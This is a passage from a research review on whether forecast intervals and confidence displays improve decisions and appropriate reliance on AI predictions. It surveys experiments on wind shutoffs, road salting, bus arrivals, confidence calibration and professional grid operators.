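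An interval also has to give people information they couldn't work out from the central forecast. If wind errors follow a bell curve with a constant standard deviation of 5 mph, the best rule is to switch off whenever the median forecast is above 48.1 mph. People can learn such a margin from experience without seeing an interval. If the standard deviation is 5 mph on some days and 15 mph on others, the right cutoff moves between 48.1 and 44.2 mph, and no fixed margin is right on both kinds of day. An interval that widens and narrows correctly is most useful in that case.

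### Wind forecasts with a 50% band

Fygenson and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, with 296, 314 and 312 participants. They drew a mean line and a 50% band on every chart. Earlier research had suggested that people make the best decisions in this task with a 50% band and switch off more often with a 95% band.

In the first experiment, the share of possible futures that passed 50 mph was 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%. None of these shares lies between 25% and 35%, so a participant who switched off whenever the 50% band crossed the line would have made the best choice on every chart. By the payoffs above, the best strategy earns about 93 cents on average over each person's 36 charts. The median participant earned 88 cents. Always switching off would have earned about 3 cents, and never switching off would have lost about 45 cents.

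The typical participant therefore decided well with a band whose edge was close to the right quantile. But every participant saw a band, so the experiments can't show how much it helped.

In the first experiment, some charts had a caption saying that expert forecasters had low or high confidence in the forecast, and others had no caption. High-confidence captions made little difference. Low-confidence captions raised the rate of shutdowns when the chance of danger was 25% and lowered it when the chance was 50% or 75%. They made people less decisive and, on both sides of the break-even point, moved them away from the choice with the best expected payoff. The simulated wind passed the limit as often as the charts implied, so participants had nothing to gain by reacting to the caption. In a real control room, low confidence might be a good reason to doubt the band, but Fygenson and colleagues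 leave open how far it should change the decision. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied such confidence statements beside charts of a single quantity.

The second experiment added icons to the caption, and the third dropped the caption and showed confidence only through the look of the band. Colour affected decisions in much the same way as text, but participants associated the red, yellow and green scheme with danger more than with uncertainty. Low confidence was also shown by a dark, blurred border around the band, meant to look like fog. Participants associated this border with danger more than they did the blurred icons, and it made them more cautious at the lower chances of danger. The effects of "medium" confidence did not differ consistently from those of high confidence.

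### Road salt and freeze warnings

Weather experiments offer a better test because many include a group that sees only a single number. In *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Participants who also saw the probability of frost made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. So did participants who saw how likely the temperature was to stay within the forecast's usual error, which is closer to an interval than a probability of frost is.

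*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a larger version from psychologist Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington, in which 304 students managed road maintenance over 120 simulated winter days. Salting cost $1,000, and a frost on untreated roads cost $6,000. The break-even chance of frost was one in six, or about 17%, so the better choice depended on whether the 0.17 quantile of the night's low temperature was below freezing.

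All participants saw a single temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, others saw it as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice to salt or not, based on the 17% rule. Nobody saw an interval, but a percentage is more directly useful for deciding whether to salt, so this is a favourable test of uncertainty information. The forecasts had an average error of 3.3°F on half of the days and twice that on the other half.

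LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, so students got no credit for lucky gambles. The table shows how much more the choices of the 284 students in the analysis cost per day, on average, than the best possible strategy, in virtual dollars.

| Shown with the temperature | Small errors first: small | Small errors first: large | Large errors first: large | Large errors first: small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
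| Nothing | 140 | 521 | 453 | 179 |
| Advice | 127 | 459 | 382 | 169 |
| Chance of frost, in percent | 91 | 355 | 452 | 165 |
| Chance of frost, in days out of 100 | 89 | 320 | 400 | 165 |

Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw a chance of frost lost about a third less than those who saw only a temperature. They salted less often when salting was unnecessary (16% of the time, against 26% for the other two groups combined) and more often when it was worthwhile (77% against 70%). Among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. These students were nearly half the sample, so the benefit is less robust than it appears from the average.

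The students also did poorly by an absolute standard. Salting every night would have cost only $76 a day more than the best strategy when errors were small, and nothing more when they were large. Even the students who saw a chance of frost lost more than that. The prize may have encouraged them to gamble, because it paid real money only for a balance above what constant salting would have left.

Students who saw the chance of frost did worst when it was close to the break-even point of 17%. When it was between 17% and 23%, they salted less often than students who did not see it, perhaps because one in five sounded too small to act on. Those who reported using a cutoff for the chance of frost named about 27% to 31% on average. A probability helps people who know their break-even point, but most of these students never worked it out, and only two of 155 described weighing the cost of salt against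 the penalty. Students who saw only a temperature often salted at 34°F, two degrees above freezing, which suggests they added their own safety margin.

Savelli and Joslyn's *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013) reports three experiments in which participants saw forecasts of the day's high and the night's low, with or without a range that should contain the temperature 80% of the time. Those who saw the range were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. They also expected a narrower range of temperatures. People who see a single number do not take it as certain, and here they overestimated the uncertainty.

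Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, explain that the range helped people decide whether to issue a freeze warning by showing whether the freezing point lay inside or outside the 80% band. This is the same edge rule as in the wind task, and it works well when the costs put the break-even chance near 10%. People decided equally well whether the range appeared as a drawn bracket or as text.

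These advantages do not seem to require much education. In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) conclude that intervals suit a broad public, even though some of their participants gave probabilities for the inside and outside of the interval that added up to more than 100%.

### Bus arrivals: intervals against dots

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest comparison between intervals and richer displays. In an online experiment, people used a simulated phone app to decide when to be at a bus stop. They earned more for waiting less, and after each choice they saw when the bus came. To make the rewards realistic, the team had surveyed transit riders about their preferences.

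Participants saw one of ten uncertainty displays or a single predicted time. One display was the quantile dotplot. In its 50-dot version, each dot marks one of 50 equally likely arrival times. If four dots lie before 18:07, the bus has a 4 in 50, or 8%, chance of coming before then. Readers can find any quantile by counting dots, whereas an interval gives only two. A cumulative distribution plot also shows every quantile, as a curve that rises from 0% to 100% over time.

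With 50-dot plots, people's choices were worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%), 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time (confidence interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative plots did nearly as well. Text, intervals and ordinary bell-shaped density plots did 1 to 5 points worse than these displays. How well text worked depended on which probability it gave, as one would expect if the best quantile to use depends on the costs.

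The gain over a single number was modest because people already did fairly well without uncertainty information. They also needed practice, as average decision quality with the best displays rose by about 5 points over the experiment. An operator who first sees a new kind of chart in an emergency would not have had that practice.

Fernandes and colleagues chose these displays partly because an earlier experiment had found that people estimated probabilities more precisely from dotplots with few dots than from density plots. Their own experiment shows that this precision carried over to decisions. But it tested only one type of decision, and a dotplot of a single arrival time takes up more space than a band does for one hour on a 24-hour chart.

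### How people misread a band

The most common mistake is to read the edge of the band as the limit of what can happen. A wind forecast whose 90% band stops at 49 mph can look safe, and one whose band reaches 51 mph can look dangerous, although the chance of passing 50 mph is close to 5% in both cases. This would explain why people shut down more often when the same forecast is shown with a 95% band than with a 50% band, since the wider band crosses the shutdown threshold sooner.

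Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, found something similar with ranges of probability. In three experiments with 96, 72 and 80 people, participants decided whether to leave a cabin threatened by wildfire, with the same payoffs as in the wind task. Some forecasts were sentences giving the chance of fire at the cabin as a range, such as 40–50%, and others were maps with risk zones. People left more often after reading a sentence than after seeing a map. They seem to have acted on the upper end of the stated range, while on a map they could see whether the cabin was near the safer side of its zone.

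Other people read a band as a range of values that will certainly occur. Savelli and Joslyn found that 36% of participants mistook the ends of the 80% bracket for the day's highest and lowest temperatures, although a key beside the bracket explained each number. Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, meaning that people mistake an expression of uncertainty for a definite forecast of something else. On average, participants decided as well with the bracket as with text, but the error led to worse choices about heat and freeze warnings.

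The researchers then tried to prevent the error by changing the design. They drew the bracket with broken lines, blurred its ends, turned it around, put the key inside it, and added a line connecting the day's high and the night's low. They also replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure. People still made the error with every version. When the researchers described the interval in text instead, 94% of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

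People can make the same mistake with demand forecasts because demand also has a daily high and low. The mistake may be more common than experiments suggest, since researchers usually tell participants in advance that the chart shows uncertainty. Professionals make similar errors with colour-coded probability maps.

People also judge risk by how wide an interval looks. The hurricane cone in US forecasts widens with time because the storm's path becomes less certain, but many people think it shows the storm growing. Joslyn and Savelli cite experiments in which participants who saw the cone expected a larger and more damaging storm than those who saw a set of possible paths. A demand band that widens toward midnight likewise means the forecast is less certain, not that demand will be higher.

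An interval's width alone is a poor guide to the chance of crossing a limit. In the earlier wind example, a median of 48.1 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph and a median of 44.2 mph with a standard deviation of 15 mph both give a 35% chance of dangerous wind. The band is three times as wide in the second forecast, but the right decision is the same. Drawing style can add to the confusion. Blurring a band's edges makes it look wider, so Fygenson and colleagues did not blur the band's own edges.

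Few charts show which values inside the interval are most likely, so people make their own assumptions. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave people prediction intervals for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns. Joslyn and Savelli cite this work as evidence that people tend to treat the values in a range as about equally likely, though other studies found that most people imagine a rough bell curve.

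The assumed shape of the forecast distribution can change a decision. Suppose a 90% band runs from 31 to 61 mph. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the chance of passing 50 mph is 33%, and the line should stay on. If every value in the band is equally likely, the chance is 38%, and the line should go off. A wrong choice here loses little, because the two choices are worth almost the same near the break-even point.

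### Studies that found little benefit, or harm

Joslyn and Savelli review several experiments in which uncertainty displays did not improve decisions. In two studies of tornado warnings, coloured probability maps led to more protective action than the standard warning outline when the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%. Tornadoes can kill, so it often makes sense to take shelter at chances well below 50%, but at those levels the two formats produced similar responses.

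In another study, people made shipping decisions using forecasts of ice thickness. Three kinds of chart, including one with shaded ranges around a median, led to much the same decisions as a sentence giving the chance of thick ice. The same forecast looked more uncertain in charts with many separate lines than in the other charts. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* reports the opposite ranking. Charts that summarized a set of forecasts led people to overestimate probabilities substantially, and a display of the separate forecasts gave the smallest error. The best format seems to depend on the question people have to answer.

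In experiments by Matzen and colleagues, a drawing choice led people to make worse decisions. Some of the maps used a more opaque colour for higher risk. When the risk zones were narrowest and the chance of fire was between 40% and 60%, people who saw these maps left the cabin less often than people who saw other maps, although leaving was the better choice. Changing the colour from blue to orange made no difference, and adding black borders around the zones removed only part of the effect. The finding may not apply to the transparent bands that forecasting software often draws. In the wind experiments, showing confidence through the band's transparency affected decisions about as much as a caption did.

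### Why a coverage guarantee does not choose an action

Conformal prediction can guarantee that an interval contains the outcome at a stated rate on average, if conditions do not change. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that this guarantee alone does not lead to good decisions.

Their main case is classification, where the output is a set of labels instead of a range of numbers. Suppose a doctor receives the set "melanoma or psoriasis" with 90% coverage. Even if psoriasis is more likely, the doctor should probably still refer the patient if missing a melanoma is far worse. To judge that, the doctor needs to know the probability of melanoma and how harmful each mistake would be, and the set provides neither.

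Unlike a set of labels, a numerical band has ordered values, so a user can see how much of the band lies above a limit. But coverage alone does not determine the right decision. With the earlier 90% band from 31 to 61 mph, the line should stay on if nearly all the probability lies between 31 and 50 mph and go off if nearly all of it lies between 50 and 61 mph. Both cases satisfy the 90% guarantee. If the edges are accurate quantiles, the user also knows that 5% of outcomes lie above 61 mph, but a conformal correction that widens both edges together guarantees only the total coverage.

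Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are the best possible guide for people who want to make their worst case as good as possible. In the wind task, if the band reaches 50 mph, the worst result is −10 cents for leaving the line on and −2 cents for switching it off. A person who follows this principle therefore uses the edge rule and switches off whenever the band touches the limit. With a 90% band, that causes many shutdowns that aren't worth their cost. Such extreme caution can be right when a mistake would be catastrophic enough to justify it.

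They also warn that people mistake average coverage for a statement about the case in front of them. Some medical papers, for example, call conformal sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty, although the coverage guarantee holds only on average across cases.

Calibrated probabilities avoid much of this difficulty, because each user can compare them with their own break-even point. A quantile forecaster already produces most of what is needed to calculate them. If the dispatcher's line has a 100 MW limit and the forecast 0.8 quantile for 18:00 is also 100 MW, the software can show a 20% chance of an overload beside the band. The company would then have to check that the line is overloaded in about 20% of such cases, since 90% coverage of a wider band would not establish that.

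A user who is shown an interval still has to know how bad each possible outcome would be. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, points out that research on charts mostly studies how people read them and pays little attention to how people value the outcomes. Most experiments tell participants the payoffs. Control room operators rarely have such a list, and two who agree on the chance of an overload may reasonably act differently if one is more concerned about customers losing power.

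When the costs are known, software can calculate the expected payoff of each choice. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025), people bid to sell an item against a computer opponent. Some saw the probability of winning at each price, and others saw the expected payoff of each price for sellers with various costs. The payoff displays led to significantly better bids. People still asked for too little, because they preferred a more certain win to a higher average payoff. Training improved their bids when the result was certain, but the improvement disappeared when the result depended on chance again.

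## Do intervals lead people to trust the right predictions?

Showing people a prediction's certainty usually changes how much they rely on it, but often doesn't make them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Most of the evidence concerns confidence scores for labels, such as "80% sure that this photo shows Chicago". Few experiments have tested intervals around numerical predictions, and none seems to have tested the most worrying case for operators, an interval that stays narrow after the model has become inaccurate.

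### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior. A dispatcher may distrust the forecasting software and still follow it every evening for lack of an alternative. Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure appropriate reliance. Only 22 papers met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of it, and 20 of them tested novices.

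Trust questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. People with higher scores also made less use of the evidence behind the advice.

A higher trust rating is not evidence that a display works. In *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026), participants saw humidity forecasts for two cities. Those who could control how much uncertainty the chart displayed trusted it more than those who saw a fixed chart, and they predicted a larger difference between the cities. The conference abstract does not report whether their predictions were more accurate.

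Measures of behaviour can mislead too. Suppose a forecaster gives good advice 80% of the time, and a dispatcher follows 70% of its advice regardless of quality. The dispatcher acts appropriately in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of cases. If the dispatcher starts following 80% of the advice, still regardless of quality, the figure rises to 68%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar in a preregistered experiment with an AI that drew on several kinds of data. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice from each kind of data. People with the richer display followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Following it more often helped because overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

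### What the width has to do

Bands help an operator choose which forecasts to rely on only if they are wider when the central forecast is likely to be further off. A company can test this by grouping past forecasts by band width and comparing the groups' errors. If errors follow a bell curve and the 80% bands are right, the average absolute error in each group should be about 62% of the group's average half-width.

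Suppose half of the dispatcher's bands extend 5 MW on either side of the forecast and the other half extend 15 MW, but the average error is 6 MW in both groups. The narrow bands then contain about 49% of outcomes and the wide ones about 95%. A dispatcher who relied more on the forecasts with narrow bands would gain nothing, because those forecasts are no more accurate than the others.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applied a test of this kind to AI forecasts of research results. It sorted the questions into five groups by interval width and found that errors were generally larger where the intervals were wider, so the widths gave some indication of how accurate the forecasts were.

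A wider interval isn't necessarily more trustworthy. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), giving an AI forecaster extra context made its 80% intervals about 21% wider on average, but their coverage did not measurably improve and was between 46% and 54% in all conditions tested.

### Confidence scores that match accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether accurate confidence scores help people choose when to rely on a model. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts from census records. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw some information about the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. A right answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

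Some workers saw a well-calibrated score stating how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. These workers switched to the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The effect held even when workers had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer.

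However, final accuracy didn't improve. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. When its confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already. When its confidence was low, switching back to their own judgement didn't help, because they found the same cases hard. A confidence score can improve decisions only if the person has information the model lacks, as a dispatcher might about a new cold store. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a small gain.

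Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a much larger experiment in which 1,224 people predicted whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. The model's confidence was either low (50–80%) or high (80–100%). The researchers told participants that the model's accuracy on earlier data was either 60% or 90%. After 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them.

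In the next 20 predictions, all groups saw the same answers from the model. Higher model confidence made people believe an answer was more likely to be right, but had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. The accuracy they had just seen had a large effect on both. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

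Zhang and colleagues showed each person a full range of scores, so people could compare one case with another, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who always saw high scores with people who always saw lower ones. Rechkemmer and Yin's result is more relevant to whether an operator would trust a forecaster more if all its bands were narrower. It also suggests that a good month could keep an operator following a forecaster after its bands have started to widen.

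### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied an AI's calibration directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

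In the first experiment, 126 people received no feedback on who was right. In the second, with another 126, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during ten practice photos. Everyone then judged 30 photos without feedback. The misuse rate is how often people followed wrong advice, and the disuse rate is how often they rejected right advice.

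| Average stated confidence | Told about calibration? | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% (correct) | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
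| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Without help, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. The group with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice far more than the group with the well-calibrated AI, but a trust survey would not have revealed the problem, because the two groups' average ratings of trust in the predictions were almost the same (5.22 and 5.17).

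With the warning and feedback, 74% of participants noticed the overconfidence and the misuse rate fell by about ten points. But the disuse rate rose by seven points, and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly. People had reason to distrust the confidence scores, but they also lost trust in the predictions, which were as accurate as before. A company that warns operators about narrow bands could have the same problem if the operators also begin to ignore a central forecast that is still good. Because the researchers gave the warning and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which caused the change.

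The participants' failure to notice was understandable. Even with feedback, ten practice photos would give an estimate of the AI's accuracy with a standard error of about 14 points, which is too imprecise to reliably detect a 10-point gap.

*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* supports the same conclusion. Its 130 participants monitored an image-sorting model and did better when the model was calibrated than when it was highly confident whether or not it was right. The full title mentions confidence intervals, but the task was classification, so this too is evidence about labels.

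### Trust after confident errors

Once operators see that a confident forecast was badly wrong, they may treat the next one differently. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. People saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions were fictional, so nobody could look up the answers.

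The researchers showed some participants a run of wrong answers with 70–100% confidence after the tenth question.

| Confident errors inserted | Winnings from question 19 on (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Right judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 188 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 147 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 118 | 5.8 | 84% |

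After a single error, the drop in bets was not statistically significant. After five errors, people were judging the answers almost as well as the control group by the end of the session, but still bet about 1.5 cents less. Five right answers with very low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

The distrust spread to other types of question. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on the other type. A dispatcher who saw storm forecasts fail might also rely less on calm-weather forecasts.

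In the game, this caution cost money because the system returned to normal immediately. In a control room it could be wise, since five confident misses in a row would more likely mean that conditions had changed. The average session lasted less than seven minutes, so the experiment can't show how long distrust lasts over weeks of shifts.

Users may lose less trust after a system fails if it disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review and study plan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cites a 2020 study by Siegling that found this effect. Dreslin and Baweja had not begun their own interviews with analysts when they wrote the paper.

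### Better scrutiny, or less reliance on everything?

Supporters of uncertainty displays hope the displays will draw attention to weak predictions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed that they can. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, and judged whether the AI had picked the right one. Participants who saw only the AI's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones.

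In another group, the AI's messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong placements. Participants accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones. However, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the AI expressed doubt, and a working system doesn't have those answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people deferred to the doubts but made no better decisions.

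Uncertainty signals that don't track errors can also make people less likely to accept predictions, whether right or wrong. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. The benefit of showing uncertainty therefore depends mainly on how well it identifies errors, and quantile intervals do this poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

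How uncertainty is displayed also matters, though not in a consistent direction. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. For two emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

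In one of these two emails, the AI scored its first choice 0.50 and the right reply 0.24. The traffic lights for these were yellow and red, which probably steered people away from the right reply. With numbers, 51 of 53 people chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with lights. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43 and both lights were yellow. There, 45 of 51 people chose correctly with lights, compared with 35 of 53 with numbers, perhaps because the matching colours prompted people to compare the replies themselves.

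The two groups also differed on one email where the AI was right, a difference Markus and colleagues can't explain. The emails came in a fixed order and the AI was wrong on only two of them, so the experiment doesn't show which format is better. It does suggest that a company colouring bands green, yellow or red should choose the cutoffs carefully, because two forecasts with quite different widths can get the same colour.

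### Experiments with numerical intervals

The confidence experiments above all tested scores or phrases attached to answers that were either right or wrong. A demand forecast is almost never exactly right, so the dispatcher has to decide how far to move toward it. Two studies tested this kind of advice.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people to estimate the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a curve of possible rents: a narrow bell curve (standard deviation $80), a wide bell curve (standard deviation $250), a skewed curve, or one with two peaks.

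People who saw a curve gave final estimates closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none, whatever the curve's shape or width. This is a warning for operators, because a wide curve should have made people rely on the prediction less than a narrow one. But the researchers drew the curves by hand and paid bonuses for estimates close to the model's prediction, which they treated as the true rent. The experiment therefore had no cases in which following the model was a mistake.

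Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people predicted outcomes such as sports results and earned money for accuracy. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser gave a confidence interval. The effect did not depend on whether the interval was 75% or 95%, or on how good the advice was.

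For numerical predictions, then, adding an interval seems to make advice more persuasive in general, including advice that people should ignore. Three findings about labels probably apply to intervals too: people mostly accept stated certainty, seldom notice miscalibration without feedback, and tend to extend distrust of the uncertainty estimate to the prediction itself. The size of these effects may differ, because an interval is harder to judge from a single outcome than a confident answer is, and people misread intervals in ways that don't apply to a percentage.

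### A narrow band around a wrong forecast

A quantile prediction interval can stay narrow after the model has failed, and a sensible operator may then do worse with the interval than without it.

Suppose the dispatcher estimates tomorrow's demand with errors that have a standard deviation of 9 MW. The model's errors are independent of the dispatcher's and usually have a standard deviation of 6 MW. The best combination puts 69% of the weight on the model and reduces the standard deviation to 5 MW. Now suppose conditions change and the standard deviation of the model's errors rises to 18 MW, while its prediction interval narrows to the width that would suit a standard deviation of 3 MW.

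| How the dispatcher weighs the forecast | Weight on the model | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|---|
| By its true accuracy | 20% | 8.0 MW |
| Not at all | 0% | 9.0 MW |
| As usual, without looking at the band | 69% | 12.8 MW |
| By the width of the band | 90% | 16.2 MW |

The dispatcher who uses the band most carefully does worst. A band of the usual width would have led to the usual 69%, so it would have failed to warn the dispatcher but added no harm.

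None of the experiments described here tested this situation, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Li and colleagues came closest, but their AI's stated confidence was 10 points too high throughout, whereas a forecaster's bands may be accurate for months and then fail. Dhuliawala and colleagues did introduce a sudden failure, but their system's answers came with confidence scores rather than intervals.

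A direct test would give people a series of numerical forecasts and ask for their own estimate before and after each one. Partway through, conditions would change without warning. One group would see no interval, another an interval that stayed narrow, and a third an interval that widened correctly. The researchers would measure how far each group moved its estimates toward the forecasts before and after the change, and how many misses people saw before they stopped following the narrow interval.

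## What has been found with professional operators?

Professional operators seem to read uncertainty displays much as the public does, but they act more cautiously. When grid operators decided in a simulation whether to shut off a power line, they responded to how wide the forecast band looked and whether it touched the danger threshold, as laypeople had. Hospital staff often misread a 95% band on a staffing forecast and felt less confident when they saw one. The evidence is thin, though, because none of the studies described here gave professionals intervals from a quantile forecaster or evaluated their decisions in live operation.

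Most of this evidence comes from four studies published in 2026. Laura Matzen of Sandia National Laboratories and colleagues ran the power-line experiments in *Decisions in the Balance*. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a forecasting prototype with hospital staff. For *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ljungberg and Kjellberg interviewed paper-mill operators and showed some of them a mock-up. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues asked people to diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with help from an AI agent.

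| Study | Who took part | Task | Uncertainty shown | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decisions in the Balance*, experiments 1–3 | Non-professionals | Simulated shutoffs | Wind forecasts at risk levels the researchers set | Decisions |
| *Decisions in the Balance*, experiment 4 | Grid operators with experience of real shutoffs | Simulated shutoffs | As above | Decisions |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | 12 ward managers or their assistants, 4 nurses | Reading forecasts in a prototype | 95% bands the researchers made by hand | Chart reading, confidence, trust, opinions |
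| Ljungberg and Kjellberg | 4 paper-mill operators | Exploring a mock-up in an imagined scenario | A confidence percentage and a blurred band | Opinions |
| Dutta and colleagues | "Participants", with no profession given in the published abstract | Simulated fault diagnosis | Likelihood scores for diagnoses | Performance, reliance, trust, confidence |

### Shutting off power lines

Utilities in areas prone to wildfire sometimes cut the power before strong winds, because wind can blow trees into live lines and start a fire. According to the US Department of Energy, most of the data collection for these decisions is automatic, but emergency staff make the final choice. Acting too early deprives critical services of power, while acting too late risks a fire.

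Matzen and colleagues simulated this choice in a task similar to the one that Fygenson and colleagues later gave to members of the public. Participants saw wind forecasts with varying chances of crossing a critical threshold and decided whether to shut off a circuit. Experiment 1 compared 15 kinds of chart and five kinds of text. In experiment 2 participants chose which charts to look at, and in experiment 3 they could combine several. Experiment 4 tested whether the results would hold for professional operators.

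Different charts of the same forecasts led to very different decisions. People relied mainly on simple visual cues, such as the width of the band and whether any part of it crossed the threshold. Letting people compare several charts did not remove the effect. Professional operators shut off the circuit more readily overall, but the same cues influenced them too.

Suppose the forecast for the strongest wind has a median of 42 mph and a standard deviation of 6 mph, and the threshold is 50 mph. The chance of crossing it is about 9%, whatever the chart looks like. But the upper edge of the band depends on which band the software draws:

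| Band | Upper edge | Decision if the operator acts when the band touches 50 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0 mph | Leave the line on |
| 80% | 49.7 mph | Leave the line on |
| 90% | 51.9 mph | Shut it off |
| 95% | 53.8 mph | Shut it off |

An operator who follows the edge of the band would therefore let whoever configured the display decide whether a town keeps its power.

The operators' caution may be reasonable. With the payoffs that Fygenson and colleagues used, leaving the line on is the better choice until the chance of dangerous wind reaches 35%. Someone who has handled real shutoffs may consider a fire much worse than those payoffs imply. If they would shut off the line at a 2% chance of dangerous wind, the edge of a 95% band is a much better guide than the edge of a 50% band. The 50% band that suits the public in this task may therefore be the wrong one for a control room. Matzen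 and colleagues likewise conclude that visual cues can help or harm, depending on how likely and how serious the outcomes are.

The simulation could not show whether operators would be as cautious when real customers lose power. It also offered only two choices, while a real utility can prepare and wait. In *Operational Weather Forecasting Dynamic Decision Making & Wildfire Mitigation*, Jeffery Carlson describes a case from Oregon in the summer of 2022. The weather was hot and dry, and forecast indices resembled those before the wind event that caused wildfires in 2020. Carlson's company, Consumers Power, sent line crews to the hazard areas, watched the weather continuously and had dispatchers ready to cut the power remotely. The dangerous conditions never developed, and the company kept the power on. Other utilities in the region shut off theirs, some starting at 3 a.m.

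One outcome is not enough to tell which utility decided better, and winds may have differed between their areas. Having crews in place let Consumers Power put off its decision until newer forecasts arrived, and a forecast for the next hour usually has a narrower interval than one for the next day. Intervals might therefore be most useful for deciding when to send crews or how long to wait. The simulated task did not test these decisions.

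### Reading a staffing forecast

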